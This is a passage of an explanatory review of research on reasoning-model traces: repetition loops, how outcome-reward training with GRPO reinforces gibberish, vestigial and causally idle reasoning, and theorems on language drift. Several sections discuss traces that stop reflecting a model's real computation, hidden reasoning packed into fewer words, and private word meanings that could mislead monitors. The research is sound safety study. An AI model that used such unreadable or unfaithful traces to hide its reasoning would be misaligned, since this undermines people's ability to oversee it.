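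OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, but then left the last digit out of the even positions and concluded that it had to be 0, which the problem rules out. It found the contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times. Each attempt made some progress, unlike in the trace about letter pairs, but followed the same wrong path. The resemblance isn't exact. QwQ was far better than the student at finding the mistake, so a hard-to-learn step was probably involved as well. Pipis and colleagues built another version of the maze that combines both mechanisms, and the model looped heavily there too.

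### Why a higher temperature only partly helps

Raising the temperature makes a model more likely to take a step other than the most probable one, which often ends a loop. This is why developers recommend running models such as R1 and QwQ at a fairly high temperature. However, a higher temperature doesn't make the model better at identifying the right step.

Suppose every failed attempt in the maze leads back to the hub. At a temperature of 1, the student takes the right path on 14 per cent of visits, so it finds the path eventually but needs about seven visits on average. The perfect learner takes it on 70 per cent of visits and needs fewer than one and a half on average.

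Pipis and colleagues measured this by training a model on walks that included some wrong turns, so that it could learn to recover from them. At a temperature of 1, the model's walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal within the limit 72 per cent of the time. In the version without a hard step, where the model's errors were small, the same temperature raised accuracy to about 99 per cent, and the walks were no longer than a perfect learner's.

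The real models look more like the hard case. At high temperatures the OpenThinker3 students almost stopped looping, but their traces remained substantially longer than QwQ's. A long trace from a small model may therefore contain much repeated reasoning that no loop counter would detect.

### What happens inside the network

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied how loops begin and why they persist. They wrote 700 problems intended to provoke loops, including square roots to hundreds of decimal places, long divisions, logic puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi. The models got stuck in two ways. In a numerical loop, a model repeats a string of digits for more than 500 digits, which is longer than any correct answer requires. In a statement loop, it repeats sentences.

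In one example of a statement loop, Qwen3-32B was solving a puzzle about twelve people who each either always lie or always tell the truth. It found two consistent solutions, one with five truth-tellers and one with four. It then reasoned that such puzzles normally have a single answer, so it must have made a mistake, and tried "another approach". It reached the same two solutions and repeated the same doubt in the same words, again and again. The puzzle does have two solutions, so the model had already solved it but kept treating the correct result as a sign of error.

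Numerical loops occurred in every type of model, including base models that had never learned to write a trace. Many of the problems make such loops likely. For example, the decimal expansion of 1/193 repeats only every 192 digits, and a model writing it out can easily slip into a shorter cycle. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. At a temperature of 0.6, the four models distilled from the original R1 got into them on 25 to 45 per cent of the problems, while none of the base and instruction-tuned models exceeded 3 per cent. Temperature also affected the two kinds differently. In the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut statement loops from 61 to 4 per cent, but numerical loops only from 31 to 15.

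To see how statement loops start, Duan and colleagues used the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. They averaged these over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups, so that sentences with similar content would tend to fall into the same group. Before the verbatim repetition began, the trace was already cycling through the same few groups in differently worded sentences, so the meaning repeated before the wording did. The same happened in OpenThinker3's trace about letter pairs.

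This early stage is full of sentences beginning with "But" or "Wait", and the model's attention to such words is unusually high just before the verbatim loop. Attention is the part of the network that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Duan and colleagues treat this increase in attention as a trigger for the loop. It could equally be a symptom, since a model that is stuck will keep reconsidering. Their comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal traces can't distinguish between these explanations.

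Their account of why loops persist is more convincing. Attention is roughly V-shaped, high for the first few tokens, low through the middle, and high again for the most recent ones. This works well in a normal trace, because the last few lines are usually the most relevant. In a loop, the last few lines are the repeated text, so the model draws mostly on its own repetitions when it predicts the next token. That makes another repetition more likely, and each repetition fills more of the recent text. The probability of the top token climbs towards 1, and the hidden states become almost identical from one cycle to the next. By then even a fairly high temperature has little effect, because the alternatives have almost no probability left.

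Holtzman and colleagues saw the same feedback in GPT-2, and Pipis and colleagues found that very little training data is needed to create it. They replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that went in circles forever. The model started each walk normally, but after it had returned to the start several times, the probability of returning again rose towards 1. Without those rare examples, the probability stayed roughly flat. Pretraining text presumably contains some pages that repeat a line many times, and that may be enough for a language model to learn that repetition tends to continue.

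The hidden states also change before the wording repeats. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these states to tell looping sentences from normal ones, and it was right about 99 per cent of the time, though a person could do the same by reading. Predicting a loop from the sentences before it is harder. The classifier gave early warning of 64 to 76 per cent of statement loops, depending on the model, typically around 40 or 50 sentences ahead. But it also flagged 24 to 34 per cent of traces that never looped, so many traces show the same change and then recover.

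### A disagreement about model size

Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation, and infer that loops don't come from limited capacity. This appears to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but the experiments differ in several ways. Duan and colleagues used problems designed to cause loops. They also ran every open model with a mild repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used.

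Their own figures narrow the gap further. Overall loop rates for the three Qwen3 models hardly change with size (29, 27 and 31 per cent at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) because two opposite trends offset each other. Statement loops, which are made of sentences, fall from 10 to 5 to 4 per cent, while numerical loops rise from 19 to 22 to 26. The R1 distillations of Qwen show a similar, weaker decline in statement loops. Larger models therefore seem to do somewhat better on statement loops, the kind that Pipis and colleagues mostly describe. Numerical loops probably have more to do with the task.

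Duan and colleagues are right that distillation doesn't always make a model prone to looping. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from a later version of R1 looped about half as often as Qwen's own reasoning model of that size. But Pipis and colleagues argue that students loop when they fail to match their teachers, so a student that learns well shouldn't loop much. Duan and colleagues' newer experiment doesn't refute that argument, because it doesn't compare students with their own teachers.

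### Do rewards for the final answer add to looping?

Models can loop without outcome-reward training. The OpenThinker3 models and the R1 distillations learned to write traces purely by imitation, without being rewarded for right answers, and several of them loop more than any other model in the table. GPT-2 looped after pretraining alone.

Reinforcement learning could make looping worse. Pipis and colleagues note that it resembles training a model on the best of its own attempts, so the model could fail to learn the hard steps in those attempts but easily learn the rechecking around them. But an endless loop earns no reward, which could discourage looping.

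The most direct evidence comes from the two Phi-4 models, one of which received some additional reinforcement learning. Their loop rates under greedy decoding were nearly the same, at 43 and 45 per cent. Duan and colleagues also found almost equal totals for the two models at a temperature of 0.6, at 41 and 42 per cent. However, the additional training was light and this is a single pair of models, so the comparison is weak evidence about a model like R1-Zero, which learned to reason entirely through rewards.

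Later training can remove loops when developers target them. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* gives a small reasoning model's loop rate as 15.74 per cent after mid-training and 14.98 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. The rate fell to 4.32 per cent after training on pairs of better and worse responses, and to 0.36 per cent after outcome-reward training. The company deliberately used looping responses as the bad examples in those pairs and added a repetition penalty during the reward stage, so the results can't show what a reward for correct answers would do alone. Loops remain common where developers haven't taken such steps. In July 2026, Liquid AI measured a rate of 22.9 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding, before applying its own fix.

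Some evidence from agents, models that act in an environment over many steps, does suggest that outcome-reward training can increase repetition. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) cites earlier work in which agents repeated actions more often after such training, and reports that the agents in its own experiment became more consistent in some of their repetitions. A common explanation is that a pointless repeated action gets credit whenever the run containing it succeeds. *Gradient Coupling* disputes this because such actions often appear more in failed runs, so on balance training ought to discourage them. Repeating an action is also different from repeating a sentence in a reasoning trace, so these results are weak evidence about traces. The Phi-4 comparison is a better guide to traces, and it shows no effect in either direction.

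## How can a reward for the final answer reinforce nonsense?

Outcome-reward training can encourage gibberish because it reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including any nonsense.

### One score for every token

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for R1. For each question $q$, the model writes a group of $G$ attempts, $o_1,\dots,o_G$. A checker gives each attempt a reward $r_i$. The algorithm converts the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group:

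$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Leaving aside two safeguards, the update then moves the model's weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t}).$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$, and the last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make token $t$ of that attempt more likely, given the text before it. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The advantage has a subscript only for the attempt, so every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

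Developers could divide the credit more finely. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that rewards each reasoning step and bases a token's credit only on the rewards from that point on. But this requires a way to judge individual steps, which is harder than checking a final answer. *SAEPO* (2026), which proposes a token-by-token alternative, says that the whole attempt still typically gets one advantage.

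Suppose a model makes five attempts at a question and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each right attempt therefore has an advantage of about +1.22, and each wrong one about −0.82. Suppose also that all five attempts are equally long, and that two of them contain a burst of gibberish that doesn't affect either result.

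| Attempt | Answer | Advantage of every token | Contains gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | +1.22 | yes |
| 2 | right | +1.22 | no |
| 3 | wrong | −0.82 | yes |
| 4 | wrong | −0.82 | no |
| 5 | wrong | −0.82 | no |

The gibberish gets +1.22 from the first attempt and −0.82 from the third. The total is about +0.4, so this update makes gibberish more likely even though it had no effect on the answers.

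### When the noise doesn't cancel

Over many updates, pushes like this one should cancel out. Two bursts can fall among five attempts in ten ways, and the average push across them is zero. In one of the ten, both bursts are in correct attempts and the push is about +2.4. In six, one burst is in a correct attempt and the other in a wrong one, and the push is about +0.4. In the remaining three, both are in wrong attempts and the push is about −1.6.

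The same holds more generally. Suppose that at some point in a trace the model starts a burst of gibberish with probability $g$, that it goes on to succeed with probability $s_1$ if it does and $s_0$ if it doesn't, and that $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With attempts of equal length, the average push on the log-odds of a burst is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{g(1-g)(s_1-s_0)}{\sigma}.$$

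If gibberish makes no difference to success, $s_1$ equals $s_0$ and the average push is zero. Training discourages gibberish if it does harm and encourages it if attempts with gibberish succeed more often, whatever the reason. The text before the burst is the same in both cases, so a real gap between $s_1$ and $s_0$ has to come from what happens afterwards. For example, if the nonsense helps the model leave an unproductive line of reasoning, training rewards the nonsense as it would a good idea.

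An average of zero also doesn't guarantee that the amount of gibberish stays the same in a particular training run. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of rare tokens, and by chance some of them will appear disproportionately often in successful attempts. Training makes those tokens more likely, and they can become common enough for people to notice, whereas a rare token that becomes less likely just stays rare.

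Luck matters most on hard questions, where few attempts succeed. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the training of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model. Asked for a distance along one side of a triangle, the model starts to put the problem in a table, then produces broken symbols, some Korean, the word "Daisy" and "You're absolutely right", before it restates the problem and gives the correct answer, 100. Every token, including "Daisy", had an advantage of 2.6458. In a group of eight attempts, this is the value for the only one to succeed. The seven failures would have had an advantage of about −0.38 each, so the same nonsense would have had to appear in all seven for the advantages to cancel out.

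Lou and colleagues call this "positive-credit contamination". They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in the above-average attempts of a smaller Qwen model during its first 50 updates. The marked passages contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint. Successful attempts therefore regularly contain bad text, but the marks cover mistakes of every kind, so the counts don't measure how much of it is gibberish. Lou and colleagues also compared GRPO's shared credit with credit for each step in a toy problem where the right action at each step is known. Shared credit always did worse, and the gap grew with longer traces, smaller groups and fewer right actions.

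Tokens with the same advantage also don't get the same update. In the standard way of turning scores into probabilities, the push on a token's own score is $A(1-p)$, where $A$ is the advantage and $p$ is the probability the model gave the token. A token that was 99 per cent likely gets a push of $0.01A$, while one that was 0.1 per cent likely gets $0.999A$, about a hundred times as much. So in a successful attempt, training pushes hardest on the tokens the model was least likely to write. *STAPO* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) traces unstable training partly to very unlikely tokens at points where the model was otherwise confident of what came next. Leaving these tokens, around 0.01 per cent of the total, out of the updates for correct answers made training steadier and raised the models' scores on mathematics. That suggests most of them weren't helping, although the method picks them by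 how unlikely they are and doesn't check whether they are nonsense.

Training pushes an unlikely token's probability down after a failed attempt as strongly as it pushes it up after a successful one, so this doesn't favour gibberish on average. But it does give a larger boost to gibberish that happens to appear in a successful attempt.

The two safeguards slow this process down. The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference model. Clipping stops crediting a token for further increases once its probability has risen by a set fraction, often 20 per cent, within one round of updates, so a token that starts at 1 per cent gains nothing from going above 1.2 per cent in that round. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that raises the clipping limit to 28 per cent, because the lower limit also held back unusual but useful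 continuations. It also drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point anyway. Both changes presumably weaken the restraints on odd text too.

### Why long failures get off lightly

The update divides each attempt's advantage by the attempt's length in tokens. A wrong attempt with an advantage of −0.82 gets a penalty of 0.00082 on each token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only 0.00004 if it is 20,000 tokens long. Repetition or nonsense that lengthens a wrong attempt therefore reduces the penalty on each token.

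According to *DAPO*, overly long attempts often contained gibberish and repeated words, and this averaging failed to penalise them effectively. The model's outputs became longer and more random as training went on. *DAPO* instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight whichever attempt it is in. The change raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics contest only from 41 to 42, but it made training more stable.

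Dividing by length dilutes the credit in long successful attempts too, so it shouldn't favour filler that lengthens right and wrong attempts alike. It favours text that lengthens failures more than successes, such as a loop that a model rarely escapes. Training still penalises such text overall, but takes longer to remove it.

### Spandrels and vestigial reasoning

1a3orn borrows the word "spandrel", biologists' term for a by-product of evolution, to describe odd text that training has reinforced only because it accompanied success. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins a few important games in red socks and then wears them to every important game. In a trace, the model might take a good step and then repeat a word several times. If the attempt succeeds, training reinforces the repetition along with the good step.

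Over enough attempts, the model would sometimes take the good step without stumbling and succeed just as often, so on average the reward would neither encourage nor discourage the stumble itself. But if the model stumbles after a fixed share of its good steps, it will still stumble more often as training makes those steps more common.

1a3orn expects that deleting a spandrel, a habit that was never useful, would do little or no harm to the model's answers, while deleting text that helped the model get unstuck would make them somewhat worse.

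Vestigial reasoning is different because the text may once have helped the model reach the right answer. Caleb Biddulph's post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* illustrates it with experiments by Andy Arditi and colleagues, in which a model decides on loan applications and a simple hidden rule determines the reward. Suppose the rule is to approve only applicants whose net income is negative. Early in training, if the model discusses income, it will probably treat a high income as a good sign and make the wrong decision. It does better when it plays income down and dwells on the applicant's master's degree, so training reinforces the talk about degrees, although degrees have nothing to do with the rule. Across several rules, Arditi and colleagues found that the model tended to mention the relevant attribute more after training if mentioning it had gone along with correct answers at the start, and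 less if it had gone along with wrong answers.

Meanwhile the model may learn to apply the rule directly when it writes its decision, without using the trace. The content of the trace then no longer affects the reward ($s_1 = s_0$ in the formula above). Training doesn't push the model to keep the old text or to remove it, so the text stays.

Biddulph predicted that the trained loan model would do nearly as well without its chain of thought, and Arditi tested this by forcing the model to start with its recommendation.

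| Condition | Decisions that follow the hidden rule |
|---|---|
| Model writes its trace first | 99.5% |
| Immediate answer, prompt still asks for an analysis | 73.6% |
| Immediate answer, prompt asks only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

So the model usually gets the answer right without the trace. If half the applications called for approval, guessing would score 50 per cent, and the model would have kept a bit over 60 per cent of its lead over guessing. Biddulph attributes the loss of the rest to the unfamiliar situation, since the model had always written an analysis during training. The gap of almost eight points between the two prompts supports this, because neither prompt gives the model any more information about the applicant. But the trace may also have helped in some cases. Biddulph notes that a model could include some indication in the trace that an applicant is Canadian and use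 it when it decides. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. The rule was also simple enough to apply in one step, so the result is weak evidence about long mathematical problems.

A fairer comparison uses a model that has learned to answer directly. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, twice on each of 40 tasks, including puzzles, once with traces and once without. They scored the traces by cutting them off at every token and measuring how far the probability of the final answer was from its value after the full trace. A score near zero means that the answer was already fixed before the trace began. The score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18.

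They also gave another model the trace without the question and checked whether it reached the same answer as it did with the question. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the models that never wrote a trace ended up about 5 points more accurate on average. Where either score was high, training with traces gave an 18-point advantage. This is better evidence than the loan test that a model can learn a task while its trace contributes almost nothing, because neither model faced an unfamiliar format.

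The idle traces in these experiments were mostly readable. On a task about rotating and cropping grids of numbers, the model's accuracy improved while its traces shrank to vague plans without intermediate results. On eight tasks where the traces had become idle, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a few dozen to a few hundred better traces from o3-mini. Reinforcement learning then made the answers depend more on the traces, and final accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to between 50 and 63 per cent.

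A commenter under *Vestigial reasoning in RL* expected that a length penalty would also remove most idle text, and Biddulph agreed that it probably would. In the loan task, though, the model might then write nothing at all. Biddulph also worried that the penalty would encourage a model to pack hidden reasoning into fewer words.

### Gibberish during the training of Meta's coding model

*CWM* (2025), a report by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, describes the Code World Model, a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The team trained it with a variant of GRPO on mathematics, programming contests and software engineering. The team notes briefly that gibberish usually lowers the reward and so becomes less common early in reinforcement learning. It can increase later, "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced" (a trajectory is a complete attempt). The team saw this especially in software-engineering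 tasks.

The early fall is what the formula predicts for harmful text. The later rise would make sense if the model had become better at recovering from gibberish, so that the text did little harm. The downward push would then be mostly gone, and luck would have more influence on whether gibberish is reinforced. The software tasks leave plenty of room for luck because an attempt can involve up to 128 rounds of commands and edits and 131,072 tokens, with one reward at the end that depends mainly on whether hidden tests pass. A garbled passage between two commands needn't affect the final code.

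To stop the increase, the team discarded every attempt that contained a token that was both rare in general and very unlikely at that point. The first condition covers roughly the rarest fifth of the model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The second requires a log-probability below

$$-\log(128{,}256)-2,$$

which is a probability of about one in a million. The team chose strict thresholds so that the filter would rarely discard a good attempt. It stopped any growth in gibberish, and worked better than detectors that used only the tokens' probability and position.

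The team also changed how credit is assigned in two other ways. It divided each attempt's loss by a fixed number of tokens rather than by the attempt's length. It also stopped dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, because that division gives some questions extra weight depending on their difficulty. For a single success among eight attempts, removing the division cuts the advantage from 2.65 to about 0.88, so a lucky attempt on a hard question has less influence.

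The passage is only a paragraph long and doesn't give figures for how common the gibberish was. It is still valuable because the gibberish appeared during ordinary training of a fairly large model, where nobody was trying to produce it. The team's explanation is that lucky attempts got reinforced, but the filter's success doesn't confirm this, because discarding garbled attempts would also have stopped the increase if the gibberish had been useful.

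### Attempts to produce gibberish on purpose

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, the paper in which the tokens "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" kept appearing, describes a deliberate attempt to train models into unreadable reasoning. The project was run at SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research. The team applied GRPO to two models distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, typically using 128 questions per update and five attempts per question. To save computing power, they trained only a small set of added weights. Most questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, or Big-Math, a larger collection that includes harder ones.

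The team trained at a high temperature of 1.5 and added an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over many possible next tokens. In several runs on GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote more and more odd tokens while its accuracy held steady or rose. Without the bonus, or at a temperature of 1.3, the team saw little or no odd text.

These temperature settings make bad tokens much more likely. Suppose the sensible next token has a probability of 99 per cent and 1,000 bad tokens share the remaining 1 per cent equally. By the temperature formula, the chance of drawing a bad token rises from 1 per cent to about 13 per cent at a temperature of 1.3, and to about 32 per cent at 1.5. A model in training can reduce this chance by becoming more confident in its first choices, but it also has to learn to carry on after a bad token, since few attempts will be free of them. Successful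 attempts will therefore contain nonsense, which the reward reinforces along with the rest of the text.

The nonsense could persist at a lower temperature. The team trained the same small model on about 64,000 Big-Math problems at a temperature of 1.5, this time without an entropy bonus, and then ran it at 1. It still wrote some nonsense and still answered correctly. The team couldn't explain why the bonus seemed necessary on GSM8K but not on Big-Math. It was also puzzling that a comparison model trained at a temperature of 1 wrote less readable text on the questions it got wrong than the model trained at 1.5 did.

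The team concluded, mainly from reading the traces, that the models had learned to ignore the gibberish. The steps needed for the answer always appeared in plain language, with nonsense before and after them. Sometimes an odd token replaced a name or a phrase that introduces a step, but the calculation didn't depend on it. When the team asked the model what a strange token meant, its answer was about different tokens. This is weak evidence, since a model may be unable to explain text that it does use.

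The team suggested training one copy of the original model on the unedited traces and another on traces with the gibberish removed, then comparing their accuracy. It didn't simply delete the gibberish from the existing model's traces, because the model would have been unfamiliar with the edited text. Researchers have tried removing text from the traces of larger models, but those results are harder to interpret. In the small models, the calculation is written out in the trace, so the gibberish is unlikely to be a hidden code, at least in simple arithmetic problems like the one about walnut trees.

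The same odd tokens appeared in separate runs, which also counts against pure luck, because luck would have favoured different tokens each time. Something in the original models, or in how high temperatures affect them, probably made certain tokens more likely to be reinforced.

The team's second approach reversed the KL penalty, rewarding the model for moving away from its starting point. The model often kept its reasoning and correct answer intact and added junk at the end, in one case repeating punctuation marks for hundreds of tokens. This is an easy way to diverge, because text after the solution can't make it wrong. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, models trained with the same kind of reward often stayed fully readable, even after two passes through GSM8K. The team suspects that at low temperatures a model rarely produces junk that it could learn to add.

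The third approach was a length budget, which the team hoped would make the 7-billion-parameter model compress its reasoning into something unreadable but useful. The reward was

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\alpha\,\bigl|n_{\text{budget}}-n\bigr|,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\alpha$ was usually 0.002. Missing the budget by 100 tokens cost 0.2, and missing it by 500 cost as much as a correct answer earned. In one run, the team mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens. After 8,000 examples, the model used about 270 tokens on problems with a budget of 10 and got 86.5 per cent of them right, compared with 88.8 per cent for the larger budget. Under the larger budget it sometimes invented a second problem to fill the space.

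Tighter budgets reduced accuracy without producing a private shorthand. With a budget of 50 tokens on every problem for about 30,000 examples, the model mostly stopped calculating and adjusted its responses to be exactly 50 tokens long. In another run, the team lowered the budget gradually and allowed a margin of 50 tokens. Responses ended up around 180 tokens long, and accuracy fell from a peak of 80 per cent to 47 per cent. The model's reasoning in that run was generally readable, though not always coherent.

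Requiring too much text may be riskier than allowing too little. A commenter on the project described training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make forecasts for prediction markets. The traces kept getting shorter, so the commenter added a penalty for straying from a target length. With a target of about 600 tokens the traces stayed normal, at about 1,000 they became strange, and at about 1,600 they turned into complete nonsense. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but the pattern is consistent with a model running out of useful things to write before it reaches the target length.

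The SPAR team acknowledges that the settings that produced gibberish in its project were unusual. Developers don't normally reward a model for moving away from its starting point, and GRPO rarely includes an entropy bonus. The high temperature also garbled the final answers, which are usually fluent in larger models. The models were small and the training runs short. The team thinks a model might start to use its nonsense tokens if it were trained for longer. 1a3orn similarly suggests that odd text begins as an accident and only later becomes useful.

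## Does outcome-reward training have to move a model away from human language?

Researchers saw agents trained with rewards drift away from English several years before reasoning models existed. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, reported that agents that started out writing natural language could still diverge radically from it when the reward measured only task success. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) gives figures for a translation game in which one agent translates French into English, a second translates that English into German, and training scores only the German. As the agents adapted to each other, the German improved by 11.32 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, while the English got 10.2 points worse. That English is much like a trace, because it is an intermediate step toward the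 output that training scores.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick it out. A speaker that learned from the reward alone, with no English to start from, got its partner model to choose correctly 98 per cent of the time on hard pairs. Human listeners who read the same messages were right half the time, no better than guessing. With another speaker, first trained on English captions, people were right 78 per cent of the time. After further training on the reward, that speaker produced messages like "it is camping camping", and people's accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Adding a KL penalty for moving away from the original captioning model repaired most of the grammar and raised their accuracy to 69 per cent.

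Some of the drift didn't look like broken English. One speaker used "tree" for the ground. Another could only choose among captions that people had written, so its messages were always fluent and true. For one pair of pictures it chose "Mike has a hat", which fitted both, and its partner still picked the right picture. Training the two networks together had given the caption some extra meaning that a person couldn't see. As Lazaridou and colleagues let more parts of both networks adapt, the partner's success rose from 88 to 96 per cent and people's fell from 92 to 88.

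A reasoning model both writes and reads its own trace, and the same reward trains both abilities. It could therefore in principle develop private conventions, and the odd senses of "watchers" and other words in o3's traces are some evidence that this happens.

### A formal definition of drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tried to prove when a reasoning model can drift and what it costs to stop it. They treat a model $\pi$ as a rule that gives a probability to every pair of trace $z$ and answer $y$ for a question $x$. They suppose that people would also write each pair with some probability $P(z,y\mid x)$, which nobody can compute but which is fixed. The model's language drift is the expected KL divergence from human language to the model:

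$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y}P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right].$$

The logarithm compares how likely people are to write a text with how likely the model is to write it, and the sum averages this over the texts that people write. The result, measured in nats, is zero if the model matches people exactly and infinite if the model could never write something a person might write.

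The average is over human texts, so the definition doesn't directly measure what the model writes. Suppose a model wrote gibberish in half its responses and matched people perfectly in the other half. It would give every human text half the probability that people do, so its drift would be only $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 nats. The definition also covers both the trace and the answer, and including the answer matters a great deal.

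### Why rewards allow drift and imitation limits it

According to Sullivan and Koller's first theorem, outcome rewards put no upper limit on drift:

$$\sup \mathrm{LD}\bigl(\pi_n^{\mathrm{RL}}\bigr)=\infty .$$

The proof imagines a perverse model $\pi^*$. For each question it writes the trace that people are least likely to write, and then gives the most likely correct answer. Now mix it with the starting model $\pi_0$:

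$$\pi_n=\frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0+\frac{n}{n+1}\,\pi^* .$$

The mixture behaves like the perverse model 90 per cent of the time at $n=9$ and 99 per cent of the time at $n=99$. Its expected reward never drops below the starting model's, because the perverse model always answers as well as possible. As $n$ increases, the probability of every ordinary trace shrinks towards zero, so drift grows without limit.

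The proof's weak point is that it counts any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls as a training run. The sequence can be as short as two models, and no learning algorithm has to produce it. A sequence in which the traces became plainer while the reward held steady would also qualify. The theorem therefore shows that an outcome reward allows drift, which was already fairly clear from R1-Zero's reward, but it gives no reason to expect drift in actual training. The reward in the proof also has no KL penalty.

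For supervised fine-tuning, Sullivan and Koller prove that there is a finite number $\gamma$ that drift can't exceed. A simplified version of the argument shows why. The training loss is the average of $-\ln\pi$ over the training texts, and a run counts as fine-tuning only if this loss never rises above its starting value $L_0$. If a question and its response make up a share $d$ of the training distribution, that text alone contributes $-d\ln\pi$ to the loss, so

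$$-\ln\pi(z,y\mid x)\le\frac{L_0}{d}.$$

The model can't assign near-zero probability to any text in the training distribution, because the loss would become too large. There are finitely many possible texts of limited length, so the model's drift from human language is also finite.

The bound can still be enormous. With a starting loss of 100 nats and a text that makes up one millionth of the distribution, the bound on $-\ln\pi$ is 100 million nats. Sullivan and Koller's own bound has a different form but a similar weakness, since it grows with the largest ratio of a text's frequency in human writing to its frequency in the training distribution.

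The proof also assumes that every possible text has some chance of appearing in the training data, but a real dataset has perhaps a few thousand solutions. A model that memorised them could keep lowering its loss on that dataset while the probability of every other human solution went to zero, and by this definition its drift would also have no limit. The two methods do differ in practice, because fine-tuning scores each token of a trace and an outcome reward doesn't, but "finite" and "infinite" overstate the difference. Sullivan and Koller accept that a fine-tuned model can drift more than a reward-trained one on the same task.

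### Does a limit on drift limit the reward?

The third theorem has the most worrying consequences. For any cap $\epsilon$ on drift, there is a looser cap $\delta$ that permits a higher expected reward:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta}\mathcal{R}(\pi)>\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon}\mathcal{R}(\pi).$$

The best possible model always gives the most likely correct answer, so it gives no probability to wrong answers that people sometimes write. This makes its drift infinite, so any model under the cap on drift must earn less reward. Mixing a little of the best possible model into the best model under the cap raises the reward. The mixture must therefore exceed the cap, or the capped model wouldn't have been the best one under it. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't both stop language drift and maximise reward, and that it may be impossible to make traces easier to monitor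 without harming performance.

That doesn't follow, because the drift in the proof can lie entirely in the answers. Take a question with two possible answers that people get right half the time. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time has a drift of

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.6\ \text{nats},$$

and one that is right 99.99 per cent of the time has a drift of about 3.9 nats, without a word of its traces having changed. By coincidence, 3.9 nats is also the score of a model that writes gibberish in 98 per cent of its responses and matches people in the remaining 2 per cent. The definition can't tell a very accurate model from a nearly unreadable one.

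It's possible to separate the two kinds of drift, since the KL divergence for a question splits into a part for the trace and a part for the answer given the trace:

$$D\bigl(P(z,y)\,\|\,\pi(z,y)\bigr)=D\bigl(P(z)\,\|\,\pi(z)\bigr)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Bigl[D\bigl(P(y\mid z)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid z)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Every term also depends on the question. Suppose a developer caps only the first part, at zero, so that the model writes traces exactly as people do. In this formal setting, the expected reward can still come arbitrarily close to the maximum, because the model can choose its answer from the question alone. A real network often can't solve a hard problem without writing down useful steps. But the theorem doesn't limit what a network can compute without writing, so it can't show how much reward a model would lose by keeping its steps readable.

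Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They agree that the drift can come from the answers alone, but still count it as language drift. Their example is a task at the frontier of human ability, where most of what people write is a wrong trace followed by a wrong answer. A model that kept writing such traces could earn more reward only by following them with right answers. They argue that the traces would then no longer mean what they used to.

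A wrong trace before a right answer would mislead anyone monitoring the model, but it need not mean that the words have changed their meaning. The model may be ignoring the trace, as in the idle traces that Yu and colleagues found. The reply also leaves out the most attractive possibility, which is a correct trace in ordinary language. Suppose people write a correct, readable solution 1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 99 per cent of the time, and a model reverses these proportions. Its drift of about 4.5 nats, all of it in the traces, reflects only an improvement at mathematics, since a person could have written every trace.

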